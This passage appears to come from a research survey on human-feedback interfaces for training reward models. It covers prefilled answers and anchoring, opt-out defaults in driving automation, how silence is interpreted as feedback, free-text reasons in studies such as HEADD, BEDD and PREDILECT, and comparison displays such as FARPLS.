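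The lack of an effect from the first three values is reassuring, but ten tables may be too few for trust or fatigue to build up, as they might in someone who answers 500 queries with a default that is nearly always right. Attitudes mattered more than demographics such as age. Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between sceptics and enthusiasts might explain these results.

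Every participant saw prefilled values, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better with an empty box. It does show how the details of a checking task change the answers.

### Prefilled labels that helped

In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), Mikulová, Straka and colleagues had four annotators mark the grammar of Czech sentences by linking each word to the word it depends on and naming the relation. Half of the time the annotators corrected the output of a parser, a program that analyses grammar, and half of the time they started from scratch. Each annotator worked both ways but never saw the same text twice.

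Annotating from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting the parser's output. Without other aids, annotators got both the link and the relation right for 95.0% of words when they corrected the parser and 94.5% when they started from scratch, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers built the reference answers by comparing all four versions of each text and settling the disagreements. Two of the four versions were annotated from scratch, so the comparison would usually have revealed a parser error that both correctors had accepted.

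The parser was already good. It got about 91% of words right on similar text, though somewhat fewer under the experiment's slightly different rules. The time saved also varied a lot. Two of the annotators each took longer with the parser's help on one of the four tasks, though the texts differed.

Prefilling suits grammar annotation because each sentence requires dozens of decisions, and a good parser removes most of the typing. Labellers comparing two clips spend most of their time watching. The two labellers in the car-racing study took around eight seconds per query, so a default that saved one second would cut the work by about 12%, compared with about 40% for the parser.

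Prefilling also seemed to improve accuracy in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021). Twenty-one students labelled tweets as supporting, opposing, merely mentioning or being unrelated to government measures against the pandemic. On 60 test tweets that experts had already labelled, the seven students who saw no suggestions were right 71% of the time. The seven who saw suggestions from a fixed model were right 91% of the time, and the seven who saw suggestions from a model that later adapted to their own answers were right 83% of the time.

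But the model had learned from expert labels that included these same test tweets. Its suggestions were right for 97% of the tweets in the fixed-model group and 94% in the adapting-model group. A student in the fixed-model group who accepted every suggestion would have scored 97%, compared with the group's actual 91%. Because only about two of the 60 suggestions were wrong, we can learn almost nothing from the accuracy figures about what people do when a suggestion is wrong.

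The tweets held back from training are more informative. The model was right on only 68% of them, and the students accepted roughly 70% of its suggestions overall. That rate did not rise from the first round to the second, so the students were not accepting everything. One student did accept nearly every suggestion, spending less than a second on each, and Beck, Lee and colleagues removed that student's answers. On a screen without suggestions, the same carelessness would probably have produced odd labels, but here it looked like agreement with the model.

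### Anchoring and agreement

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their judgments towards a value already in front of them. Psychologists first demonstrated it with numerical estimates in the 1970s. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured it in grammar labels, using two parsers, Turbo and RBG, that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes.

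Five trained students worked on 360 English sentences. For each sentence, one student wrote the labels from scratch and a second reviewed them. A third student corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. This produced three sets of labels, each meant to be correct. The researchers scored the two parsers against each set by the share of words for which both the link and the relation matched.

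| Reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch and reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

Each parser scored highest against labels that began as its own output. Each also scored higher against labels that began as the other parser's output than against those written from scratch, because the two parsers share some tendencies that people don't. If the students had found the right label every time, the three sets would be identical and each parser would have the same score in every row.

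Where the sets differed, the fifth student judged which label was better without knowing its source. These judges preferred the labels written from scratch in about 57% to 64% of cases. So prefilling lowered quality in this experiment, whereas Mikulová and colleagues found no loss. One possible reason is that their parser was more accurate. Another is that two people had worked on the labels written from scratch in the 2016 study, while only one person had checked each parser's output. The second person's work may account for part of the difference in quality, but it can't explain why each parser scored so well against its own corrected output.

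The same pull towards a preselected label can raise agreement between people without making them more accurate. Suppose two people label clips as safe or unsafe, and each is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of clips. Now suppose software that is also right 90% of the time fills in the answers, and both people accept all of them. Agreement rises to 100%, but accuracy stays at 90%.

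Agreement between annotators rose in all the studies that measured it. Among the students who labelled tweets, Fleiss' kappa was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.78 with suggestions from the fixed model. Berzak and colleagues cite an older experiment in which agreement on word classes was 92.8% when annotators worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. Some of these gains may reflect better labels, but it's impossible to tell how much from agreement alone.

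Shared mistakes are also worse for a reward model than scattered ones, because they don't average out over many answers. If the reward model itself chose the preselected answers, anchoring would also move people's answers towards its predictions. Testing the model against those answers would then make it look better than it is, just as each parser looked best against labels derived from its own output.

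### A countdown that switches on the automation

When a system asks a driver for a decision while the car is moving, the designer must also choose what happens if the driver does nothing. Hock, Babel and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Opt-Out Permission Policies to Maximize the Use of Automated Driving*, tested such a default with 19 students in a driving simulator. They hoped it would encourage people to use the automation, as defaults had increased consent to organ donation and enrolment in retirement plans.

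Each student drove on a rural road, a highway and city streets. Nine times along the way, for example before a traffic jam, a voice announced that automated driving was available. The students saw one of three versions of the touch screen:

- With the opt-out screen, a ten-second countdown began, and the automation switched on at the end unless the driver refused.
- With the opt-in screen, the same countdown ended with the driver still in control unless they had accepted.
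- The control screen had a single button for switching on the automation and no countdown.

In all versions, drivers could switch the automation on or off by hand at any time while it was available.

The opt-out screen did not increase use of the automation. Students drove 94% of the track in automated mode with the control screen, 89% with the opt-out screen and 84% with the opt-in screen. Only the difference between the control and opt-in screens was statistically significant. Hock and colleagues suggest that a single button made the decision simpler. With six or seven students per group, nearly all keen to try the automation, the study was unlikely to detect a default effect. Drivers with the opt-out screen let the countdown run out in only 13% of cases, and in most of the others they switched the automation on before it ended.

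Students rated the opt-out screen as more persuasive (3.9 on a seven-point scale) than the opt-in screen (2.7) or the control (2.0). The paper's summary also describes the opt-out screen as more patronising, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Students rated all three screens about the same for comfort and trust.

The individual incidents are more worrying than the ratings. One driver heard that the automation would start in ten seconds, believed it was already on and approached the end of a traffic jam at about 100 km/h. Only an emergency stop prevented a collision. Another was changing lanes when the automation took over and steered the car back. A third was too busy with a difficult junction to notice the announcement and was surprised when the car began to drive itself.

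A live feedback system that treats silence as approval would repeat the mistake made with the driver at the junction, who hadn't agreed to anything. It would do so most often in complicated situations, when people have the least attention to spare. The grid-world agents trained by Frye and Feige avoid this because they wait for an answer before moving. A car on a highway can't always wait, so its designer would have to choose a safe action for when nobody responds. These examples don't show how often people leave a wrong preselected answer in place when they judge recordings, where they can take as long as they like.

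### What silence means when people train a virtual dog

Silence can still carry information if the software learns how a particular person uses it. Dog trainers, for instance, often reward good behaviour with a treat and do nothing after a mistake, so no treat means the dog did something wrong. If a trainer only scolds, silence means the dog did nothing wrong.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues built learning programs around this idea in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014). In a fuller account, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), Loftin, Peng and colleagues classified 227 training sessions by how people gave feedback. In 125 sessions, people usually rewarded right moves and stayed silent after wrong ones. In 93, they usually responded to both. In six, they relied mainly on punishment, and in the other three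 they rarely responded at all. A program that treats silence as approval would therefore have misinterpreted the feedback in more than half of the sessions.

Their model has three numbers. The trainer misjudges a move with probability ε, stays silent with probability s₁ after a move they consider right, and stays silent with probability s₂ after a move they consider wrong. This gives

P(silence | right move) = (1 − ε)s₁ + εs₂

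P(silence | wrong move) = εs₁ + (1 − ε)s₂

Suppose a trainer misjudges 10% of moves and, before any feedback, a move has an even chance of being right. The table shows how likely a move is to be right when the trainer gives no feedback on it, for trainers with different feedback habits.

| Trainer's habit | s₁ | s₂ | Chance that the move was right, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
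| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% |

A program called SABL uses fixed values for s₁ and s₂. Both were 0.1 in the experiments, as in the top row, so SABL ignored silence. A later version, I-SABL, estimates the trainer's habit during training. It starts with situations where explicit rewards or punishments have already made the right move fairly clear, and checks whether the trainer tended to be silent after right or wrong moves. It then uses that pattern to interpret silence in other situations, which improves its estimate of the habit.

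To test the programs, people trained a cartoon dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve places, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Each person could press a key to reward or punish the dog, and ended the session when it seemed to have learned the task or to be unable to learn more.

SABL learned the correct move for all twelve places in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two programs that treated feedback as a numerical score. All three programs ignored silence. The evidence for using silence comes from another experiment, with people from dog-training forums, in which I-SABL, which does use it, learned every move in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. I-SABL also needed significantly fewer moves to do so. Loftin and colleagues think SABL did worse than before because people with experience of training dogs are more likely to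 give only rewards. Silence from these people is also the most informative, so the benefit may be smaller with other users.

The model can account for some inattention. If a trainer who mostly rewards looks away half the time, regardless of what the dog does, s₁ rises from 0.1 to 0.55 and s₂ from 0.9 to 0.95. Silence then implies a 39% chance that the move was right instead of 18%, so it is weaker evidence of a mistake. The model would give wrong estimates if the person looked away mainly at difficult moments, like the driver at the junction. It also assumes that the trainer's habits are fixed, although people may change how they train as the dog improves.

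Designers who preselect an answer usually assume that everyone responds to it in the same way. If they know how often people overlook a wrong default, the software could instead estimate how likely an unchanged answer is to be right.

### Thirteen minutes saved, twenty labels wrong

In a hypothetical example, a person answers 1,000 queries, each with the most common answer preselected. The preselected answer is right for 800 queries and saves one second on each, or 13 minutes and 20 seconds in total. It is wrong for the other 200, and the person leaves 20 of these (10%) unchanged.

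The result is 20 wrong labels. Overall accuracy is 98%, but all 20 errors are in the less common cases, where one label in ten is wrong. If the preselected answer is "no safety problem", each error is a missed safety problem.

Ten percent may also be optimistic. The next table keeps the other assumptions but replaces that figure with the rates at which the crowd workers missed different kinds of error in the emissions figures.

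| Share of wrong defaults left in place | Wrong labels | Overall accuracy | Time saved per wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (assumed) | 20 | 98.0% | 40 s |
| 18%, as for wrong digits | 36 | 96.4% | 22 s |
| 23%, as for the wrong year or category | 46 | 95.4% | 17 s |
| 69%, as for broken rules | 138 | 86.2% | 6 s |

Spotting a pothole in a clip may be easier or harder than any of these tasks, so the rows show a range of possibilities, not a forecast. The table also doesn't account for the mistakes people would make with nothing preselected. If they would have missed 5% of the less common cases anyway, the default in the top row causes 10 of the 20 wrong labels. An experiment would need a version without a default to measure how many errors the default causes.

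The time saved would not be enough to find the mistakes. At eight seconds per query, the person could recheck about 100 answers in the 13 minutes saved. The 20 wrong answers are scattered among the 820 that the person left unchanged, so rechecking 100 of those at random would find only two or three.

Whether the time saved justifies the extra errors depends on how the answers will be used. Saving thousands of hours may justify a few extra errors in a large set of grammar labels. Safety reports are collected to find rare cases, so saving 13 minutes does not seem worth the extra errors there.

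### Ways to reduce the errors

The simplest remedy is to preselect nothing. This adds little work to clip comparisons, because each answer takes only a click or two. People may still answer carelessly, but every recorded answer will be one that someone selected.

Some designs keep the suggestion but make the person confirm it. In the 2016 grammar study, students had to delete a # sign next to each word to approve the parser's labels. This step was meant to stop them from passively accepting everything, but the anchoring effect was still large. The crowd workers who checked emissions figures had to mark each one Correct or Incorrect, and they still missed many errors. Neither experiment included a version without the confirmation step, so it may have helped somewhat, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the suggestion influences people before they click.

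Another option is to make reporting a problem as easy as reporting that there is none. People in the emissions study caught more errors when they didn't have to type in the right value, but they also made more needless corrections. Beck, Eckman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having one group of people flag errors and another correct them. On a feedback screen, one person could mark a clip as unsafe with a single click, and someone else could later say whether the cause was a pothole or another car.

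Planted checks are queries with a deliberately wrong default, mixed in with the real ones to see whether the person notices the error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues propose spreading them throughout a task and adapting the task to the results, but this is also untested. In a related method, Yuan and colleagues excluded workers who did badly on questions experts had already answered.

Fifty planted checks, at eight seconds each, take almost seven minutes, which is half the time the default saves in the example. If someone misses five of the 50, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The checks also need to include errors that are hard to see, since a person who notices every wrong digit may still miss most broken rules. With a reasonable estimate of the miss rate, the software could give unchanged answers less weight. In the example, 800 of the 820 unchanged answers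 (97.6%) are right. If people left 69% of wrong defaults in place, only 85% of unchanged answers would be right.

Response times can reveal the most careless answers without adding to the person's work. Nobody can compare two clips properly before both have finished playing, so an answer given sooner is suspect. Checking response times would have caught the student who accepted suggestions in under a second, but not the crowd workers, who spent just as long on the errors they missed.

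In the Czech study, automatic checks for forbidden label combinations did not clearly help on their own. When annotators could also see another analysis of the same sentence, accuracy rose from 95.0% to 96.6% with the parser's help and from 94.5% to 96.8% without it. In the emissions study, the bonus for accuracy made no difference, perhaps because it was small or people were already trying.

Berzak and colleagues suggest filling in only the labels on which several programs agree. In their data, approved labels that came from just one parser were much worse than labels written from scratch, while those that both parsers shared were nearly as good. They didn't test this approach. It would also fit badly with the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues, because that system selects the pairs of clips on which its reward models disagree most, and the approach would leave those answers blank.

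## Reasons in people's own words for driving and game-playing agents

A list of reasons limits people to those the designer anticipated. In the car-racing game, for example, nobody could record that a collision had pushed the car into a pothole. A text box would have let people write that and say which moment mattered. Their answers could also have shown that they had misunderstood the question.

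But writing takes longer than clicking, and a reward model can't learn from a sentence until a person or a program has turned it into numbers.

### Explaining what a car did

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues asked people to explain a car's behaviour in writing, then asked others to rate the explanations. They published the results as a dataset called HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions).

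The researchers made 14 animated driving scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds and seen from above, with one car in blue. In one scene, a ball rolls onto the road from behind a truck and the blue car brakes sharply, just before a child appears. In another, a building hides a pedestrian crossing until the car has almost reached it. Other scenes are more about saving time or keeping the ride comfortable, such as overtaking a slow driver or slowing for a sharp bend.

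Fifty-four people each watched seven scenes and answered four questions about each one. The examples are shortened answers about the hidden crossing.

| Kind of explanation | What people had to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | what the blue car did | it turned right and waited for the pedestrians |
| Purpose | why it chose these actions over others to reach its goal | to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe |
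| Mechanism | how the scene influenced it | two people were waiting to cross, and the turn was tight |
| Counterfactual | what change to the scene would make it act differently | without pedestrians, it could have sped up at once |

Half of the writers read that the car was self-driving, while the others read only that it was a car. The task took a median of 27 minutes, or almost a minute per answer, including watching time. The labellers in the car-racing study needed about eight seconds for a whole query, though they watched shorter clips.

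Another 382 people then rated 986 of the explanations, excluding the descriptions. Each watched one scene and rated 13 explanations of it on five-point scales. They judged how detailed, satisfying and complete each explanation was, whether it helped them decide when to trust the car, and how much it referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. The researchers averaged the ratings for detail, satisfaction and completeness into a quality score.

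Answers to the purpose and mechanism questions both scored slightly higher than counterfactuals, by about the same amount. The content of the explanations mattered more than the question. Whatever people had been asked, explanations that seemed to refer more to the car's goals got higher ratings for quality and trust, and this feature was the best predictor of both ratings. Whether the writer thought the car was self-driving made no detectable difference.

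Answers to the counterfactual question were at a disadvantage because people were asked for a change to the scene rather than a reason. Length doesn't explain their low scores, since they were the longest explanations and longer ones generally scored higher. The ratings also measure only how good an explanation seemed to the reader. Gyevnar and colleagues note that a satisfying explanation may not help anyone predict what the car will do next.

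### From explanations to a list of reasons

The results suggest that a list of reasons should include purposes. The entries Car, Chuckhole and Grass on the car-racing screen only name objects, whereas "kept clear of other cars" or "cut the corner to get further" would describe what the car seemed to be trying to do. People often mention purposes even when asked only for a description, and 38% of such answers contained wording such as "in order to" or "wait to". The keyword search behind this figure also counted phrases like "have to", which don't always express a goal, so the true share may be lower.

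Letting people choose more than one entry may also help. In 73% of the rated explanations, people combined at least two kinds, usually without being told to. This suggests that a single choice would often leave something out, although combining a purpose with a mechanism isn't quite the same as having two reasons for a preference.

However, a person explaining a car's behaviour gives the car's apparent reasons, not their own reasons for preferring one drive to another. Someone may understand that a car cut in sharply to reach its exit and still prefer the clip in which it missed the exit. "It wanted to reach the exit" would then explain the rejected drive well without identifying what was wrong with it. A list of purposes therefore also needs a way to record whether the person approves.

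People may also name a purpose that the agent never had. They attribute intentions to self-driving cars as readily as to human drivers, so they may credit an agent with caution when it just happened to slow down near a pedestrian. A reason that refers to something visible, such as the distance to the pedestrian, is easier to check against the recording.

### Text and fixed questions in Minecraft

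*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) collected written reasons and fixed-choice answers about agents playing Minecraft, a game of exploring a landscape and building with blocks. The agents had to find a cave, make and photograph a waterfall, pen farm animals in a village, or build a house that matched its neighbours. None of these tasks has a programmed reward.

Sixty-five crowd workers, who had passed a test of basic Minecraft knowledge, made 3,049 comparisons. Each comparison showed videos of two players attempting the same task from the same starting point. There were 17 players in total: agents from 13 competition teams, an agent that imitated recorded play, one that acted at random, and two human experts. The form had four parts, in this order:

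1. questions about what each player had achieved, such as whether it had entered a cave
2. four to seven comparative questions, such as which player moved more efficiently or seemed more human
3. a choice of the better player overall, or a draw
4. a written justification of at least 100 characters

Each comparison took about five minutes, including watching the videos. The researchers spent almost $15,000, or roughly $4.90 per comparison. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated a cost of less than one cent for a one-click answer about a very short clip.

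The workers wrote about 114,000 words, an average of 37 per comparison. Milani and colleagues analysed only the texts' length and tone, which a program classified as positive, neutral or negative. The tone was positive in 92% of justifications when one of the two players was a human expert, and in 63% when one was the random agent. Tone reveals little about the workers' reasons. For example, one worker wrote that "the left player completed all the requirements, while the right player did nothing", and a single tone score can't show which player was praised.

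The fixed questions gave usable results immediately. They showed, for example, that the best team's agent came closer than other agents to the human experts' rate of creating waterfalls, but still chose poor locations and took poor pictures. The written reasons may contain more information, but someone would have to read them or train a program to do so.

Workers wrote slightly less about the animal pen (198 characters on average) than about the waterfall (218). The researchers suggest this is because the pen's form had six questions about achievements, compared with two for the waterfall, and those six had already covered many of the reasons. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the difference is only about three words and the tasks also differed in difficulty.

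The order of the form is a bigger problem for interpreting the text. People who have just compared how efficiently two players moved are more likely to mention efficiency afterwards. The instructions also told workers that the specific questions might help them decide. A designer who wants to know what people notice without prompting should put the text box first.

### Coding the answers by hand

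A second study from the same year did analyse what people wrote. Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, showed 192 people pairs of videos in which a game character ran to a target. A person controlled the character in one video and an AI agent controlled it in the other. Each judge saw six pairs, for a total of 1,152 judgments, and answered three questions about each pair:

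- which video showed movement more like a human's in the real world
- why they thought so, in their own words
- how certain they were

The median judge identified the human-controlled character in 83% of pairs when the other character was controlled by either of two older agents. A third agent had finer steering and was trained with penalties for jerky camera movements, collisions and slow progress. In pairs with this agent, the median was 50%, the same as chance.

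To analyse the reasons, two annotators began with a list of categories, or codes, from earlier research. They applied them separately to 53 answers, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions over several rounds. They ended up with six codes:

| Code | What the judge mentioned |
|---|---|
| Smoothness | steady or jerky movement of the character or camera |
| Goal-directedness | whether the character seemed to know where it was going |
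| Collision avoidance | whether it ran into things |
| Response to surroundings | whether it kept to paths or collected useful items |
| Intuition | a feeling, with no specific behaviour |
| Self-reference | a similarity to how the judge moves or plays |

For the first four codes, the annotators also noted whether the judge saw more or less of the quality, and in which of the two characters. One judge wrote that the more human character ran straight to where he needed to go, while the other ran in circles and into objects. The annotators gave this answer four codes: more smoothness and more goal-directedness for the first character, and less goal-directedness and less collision avoidance for the second.

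The annotators then coded 395 answers from the judges who had seen the new agent or one of the older ones. Both annotators coded 99 of these, and their agreement averaged 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, a two-person measure similar to Fleiss' kappa. The remaining disagreements came mainly from ambiguous wording, so the researchers settled each one by choosing one annotator's code at random. Hand coding a few hundred answers is therefore possible, but it takes a lot of discussion and still leaves some errors.

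Smoothness was the most common reason, making up about 40% of the codes for characters that judges considered human-like and 49% for those they didn't. Judges who were right more than 80% of the time mentioned it about as often as the others, but they more often treated smooth movement as a sign of a human, while the less accurate judges more often treated it as a sign of a machine. If a list had offered only "smoothness", both groups would have ticked the same entry for opposite reasons, so "moved more smoothly" and "moved too smoothly" need separate entries.

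The written answers also showed that some judges had misunderstood the question, which was about movement in the real world. Of the 53 answers in the first sample, 11 were clearly about how people play video games, only two were clearly about the real world, and the annotators couldn't classify the other 40. Milani and colleagues suspect that earlier questions about gaming experience had made judges think of games. They would probably have missed this problem if judges had picked their answers from a list.

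These findings support using a text box in a small first trial. The designer can group the answers by reason, reword any question that people misread, and turn the common reasons into a list. An optional text box next to the list could then collect reasons that the list doesn't cover.

### Training a reward model with comments

A language model can do the coding automatically. Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, used GPT-4 to work out what each comment refers to, and trained the reward model on the matching parts of the clip. They tested this on a simulated robot that has to reach a star while moving among three people. The process has five steps:

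1. The person chooses between two clips, or answers "none" if they have no preference.
2. A text box asks why. The preferred clip stays on the screen so that the person can watch it again, and they can leave the box empty if they aren't sure.
3. GPT-4 receives the comment, a short description of the robot's task and a list of three features: distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed. For each feature that the comment mentions, it returns whether the person was satisfied and whether the value was high or low.
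4. Software measures these features at every step of the preferred clip and finds the stretch where the value is highest or lowest. The paper calls this stretch a highlight.
5. The reward model learns from the preference as usual, and also learns to give higher scores to praised highlights and lower scores to criticised ones.

For example, one participant wrote that the robot came less close to hitting a person or wall and moved more slowly. GPT-4 turned this into "distance to human, positive, high" and "speed, positive, low". The software then found the stretch where the robot was furthest from people and the stretch where it was slowest, and treated both as praised.

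With L as the usual cross-entropy loss, training minimises

L − α₊ × (score of praised highlights) + α₋ × (score of criticised highlights)

The settings α₊ and α₋ control how much weight the comments get. The paper prints the two added terms with signs opposite to those implied by its text, which states that praised highlights should score higher. A highlight's pull on the score, unlike a preference's, never weakens as the score rises. If the settings are too large, the comments could outweigh the preferences.

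In the user study, 20 people answered 20 queries each with the text box, and another 20 did so without it. When people with the text box had a preference, they explained it 61% of the time. The robot trained with comments reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained on preferences alone. In a separate test, the researchers used only the safety-related features, such as distance to people and walls. The resulting robot applied more of the simulated force that pushes it away from people, so a designer can use the same comments to train a more cautious robot.

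The comparison matched the number of queries but not the time, as with Basu and colleagues' feature questions, so it doesn't show that text is worth the extra effort. The paper gives only an overall duration of about 25 minutes.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from what people wrote, because the highlights give the reward model three measurements that the designer chose for their relevance to the task. Comparing PREDILECT with a version that places highlights at random would show whether the comments helped.

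In tests with a synthetic labeller, a simulated running robot called Cheetah learned faster from 200 queries with reasons than from 400 without. A weakness of these tests is that the synthetic reasons always concerned forward speed, which is most of what the programmed reward measures. Highlights without preferences reached a final reward of 635, compared with 2,378 for the full method, so the reasons added to the preferences but couldn't replace them.

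People can write anything, but GPT-4 reduces each remark to one of 12 possible results by assigning it one of three features, one of two opinions and one of two values. A list with the same 12 entries could record this information without a language model, much like the feature questions in the driving simulator. But with free text, people don't see the features beforehand, so they don't get their reasons from the screen, and the designer can process the stored comments again later with a longer list.

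### How the extraction can fail

Holk and colleagues compared GPT-4's results with those of one human labeller. GPT-4 was right about features in 86% of cases, the person's opinion in 77%, and high or low values in 80%. These figures match 30, 27 and 28 out of 35, so the check may have covered only 35 cases. If so, the true accuracy for features could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 94%.

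Adding a feature the person never mentioned does more harm than missing one they did. If GPT-4 misses a feature, the software still has the preference and loses only the extra information. If it adds one, the reward model learns from a reason the person didn't give. About 12% of the features GPT-4 returned were added in this way. Most of them fitted the description of the robot's task in GPT-4's instructions, which suggests that it filled gaps in the comments with the designer's own goals. Those goals then appear in the training data as if users had asked for them.

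GPT-4 misread comments about speed most often. One participant praised a robot for keeping its distance and moving "at a slower pace", and GPT-4 returned "speed, negative, high". Both the opinion and the value were wrong, since the participant was satisfied and the speed was low. The two errors partly cancel out, because the software lowers the score of the fastest stretch instead of raising the score of the slowest, and both changes favour slower driving. If only the opinion had been wrong, the reward model would have learned to favour speed. Counting opinion and value errors separately therefore doesn't show how often the reward model learns the wrong preference.

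More recent language models would probably misread fewer comments, but the software can choose the wrong moment to highlight even when it reads a comment correctly. Suppose the robot in the preferred clip starts 3 metres from the nearest person, passes someone at 0.9 metres and ends 3.4 metres from the nearest person. If the comment is "it came too close", the software looks for the shortest distance and correctly finds the moment of passing. If the comment is "it kept a better distance", the software looks for the longest distance and finds the end of the clip, when nobody was nearby. The commenter probably meant that the robot passed at a safer distance than in the other clip, but the software searches only the preferred one. Many reasons describe what went wrong in the rejected clip, as several of the Minecraft justifications do, so a better version would search both clips.

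### Whether the stated reason drove the choice

People may choose on a general impression and think of a reason only when asked for one. If they then name whatever is easiest to put into words, the weights learned from Basu and colleagues' feature questions will be wrong. PREDILECT is less sensitive to this because it treats a comment as a sign of what the person likes or dislikes. "It kept its distance" can be useful even if something else decided the choice, as long as the person cares about distance.

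The studies offer only indirect evidence. In the navigation study, Milani and colleagues found no difference between the kinds of reasons judges gave for the older agent, which they could usually recognise, and for the new one, which they couldn't. So a sensible reason doesn't indicate that the judge noticed a useful difference. This doesn't mean the judges made their reasons up, since someone can honestly rely on how smoothly a player moves and still be wrong about which player is human.

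Requiring an explanation can also push people to invent reasons. The Minecraft form required 100 characters even from workers who couldn't say why they preferred a player. In PREDILECT, where the box was optional, people left it empty for 39% of their preferences. Some may not have known their reason and others may have wanted to finish sooner, but a compulsory box would have made both groups write something.

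If someone says they preferred a clip because the robot was slower, software can check the recordings to see whether it was. This would catch false statements, but not true ones that played no part in the choice. To find those, a researcher could use the simulator to change only the feature the person named, in this case by showing the same pair of clips again with both robots moving at the same speed. A person who still prefers the same clip just as consistently probably had another reason.

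## Displays that help people compare recordings

People can only give reasons based on what they noticed in the recording. Before designing the *FARPLS* screen, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) had twelve people compare 36 pairs of videos on the plain two-clip screen of Christiano and colleagues. In each video, a simulated robot arm picks up one of six cans and puts it in a bin. One participant missed a can bumping against the table. Another thought the robot must never knock a can over, because it wouldn't be able to pick it up again, but changed his mind after seeing a robot pick up a fallen can. A third called the work "incredibly tedious".

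The designs in this section leave the judgment to the person but change what they see while making it.

### Marking moments and unusual features

FARPLS (Feature-Augmented Robot trajectory Preference Labeling System) measures eleven features of every recording, chosen based on what the twelve participants said they cared about. Three concern safety (collisions, distances and contact force), four concern efficiency (speed, path length, time and power use), and four concern quality (smoothness of speed, smoothness of path, orientation and grip position). Viewers cannot see contact force or power use from the video alone.

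Buttons below the videos link to key moments, such as a collision, the can reaching its highest point or its release. Hovering over a button shows a still from the camera angle with the best view of the moment. Clicking it replays the moment in a loop. If both recordings contain the moment, as with the release, the two loops play side by side.

Next to the buttons, a chart shows how one feature varies across all recordings, with lines marking the values for the two videos. The software picks the feature on which a recording is most unusual:

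|value − average| / standard deviation

Each recording gets its own chart showing its most unusual feature, unless that feature is the same for both. The most unusual feature may not be an important one. Suppose a robot's path length is 2.4 standard deviations above average and its contact force is 1.5 above. The chart shows path length, which people can already see in the video, and leaves out contact force, which they can't. Some participants in the later study asked for features that can't be seen in the video to be displayed all the time.

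FARPLS also chooses the order of the pairs. It groups recordings with similar features into clusters and begins with pairs from clusters the person hasn't seen, so the person learns early how much the robot's behaviour varies. After that, it prioritises pairs that few people have labelled. It ranks these by how similar the two recordings are, how familiar the person is with that combination of clusters, and how much other labellers disagreed.

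After the first 15 pairs, and then after every ten, the software repeats a pair the person has already judged. If the answer is the same as before, a message praises the person's care. Otherwise, the message asks whether they are tired and suggests a break.

### Forty-two labellers

Lyu and colleagues gave 21 people the full system and another 21 a plain screen with the same progress bar. Everyone judged 105 pairs and ten repeats, but the plain screen gave no feedback on the answers. Ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

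| | Plain screen | FARPLS | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% | yes |
| Labelling time | 22 min 30 s | 31 min 17 s | yes |
| Easy to establish criteria | 4.67 | 5.62 | yes |
| Boring | 4.95 | 4.19 | yes |
| Rewarding | 3.48 | 4.71 | yes |
| Mentally challenging | 3.28 | 3.00 | no |
| Confident in the labels | 4.81 | 5.29 | no |
| May have overlooked details | 4.00 | 3.90 | no |

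The gain in consistency is one more matching answer in ten. It's hard to tell what caused it, because the groups differed in the charts, buttons, order of pairs and messages all at once. The messages let people know that someone was checking their answers, which may have made them more careful. The two groups also judged different selections from the 435 possible pairs, so the FARPLS group's repeated pairs may have been easier. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the parts separately.

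The result for mental effort is also uncertain. It rests on a single question, and with groups of this size the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of about 1.2 points to a rise of 0.7. The extra time is clearer. FARPLS took nine minutes longer, enough for someone with the plain screen to judge about 45 more pairs. The difference may shrink with practice, since the time per pair fell faster with FARPLS than with the plain screen.

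The 105 more consistent answers are more useful than the 150 less consistent ones only if a robot learns better from them. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a reward model to test this, because they thought they had too little data.

The display also changed which features people considered. With the plain screen, 18 of 21 people had overlooked power use and 14 had overlooked contact force. With FARPLS, people reported noticing all eleven features, and one said he would use power to decide when the more important criteria didn't separate the videos. He might have called such a pair equal on a plain screen, but with the chart he chooses one, and the usual conversion records that choice as a full preference, just as it would if one robot had avoided a collision. A display that helps people break ties therefore works best with labels that also record how much the difference matters.

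### Comparing groups of recordings

FARPLS still shows one pair of recordings at a time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that shows an overview of all the agent's recent behaviour and lets people compare groups of recordings.

The overview is a ring-shaped chart. Each segment in the innermost ring is one recording, and segments in the outer rings represent groups of similar recordings, with larger groups farther out. The software measures how closely two movements match after stretching or compressing them in time, so a slow hop and a fast hop can count as similar. It then repeatedly merges the most similar groups.

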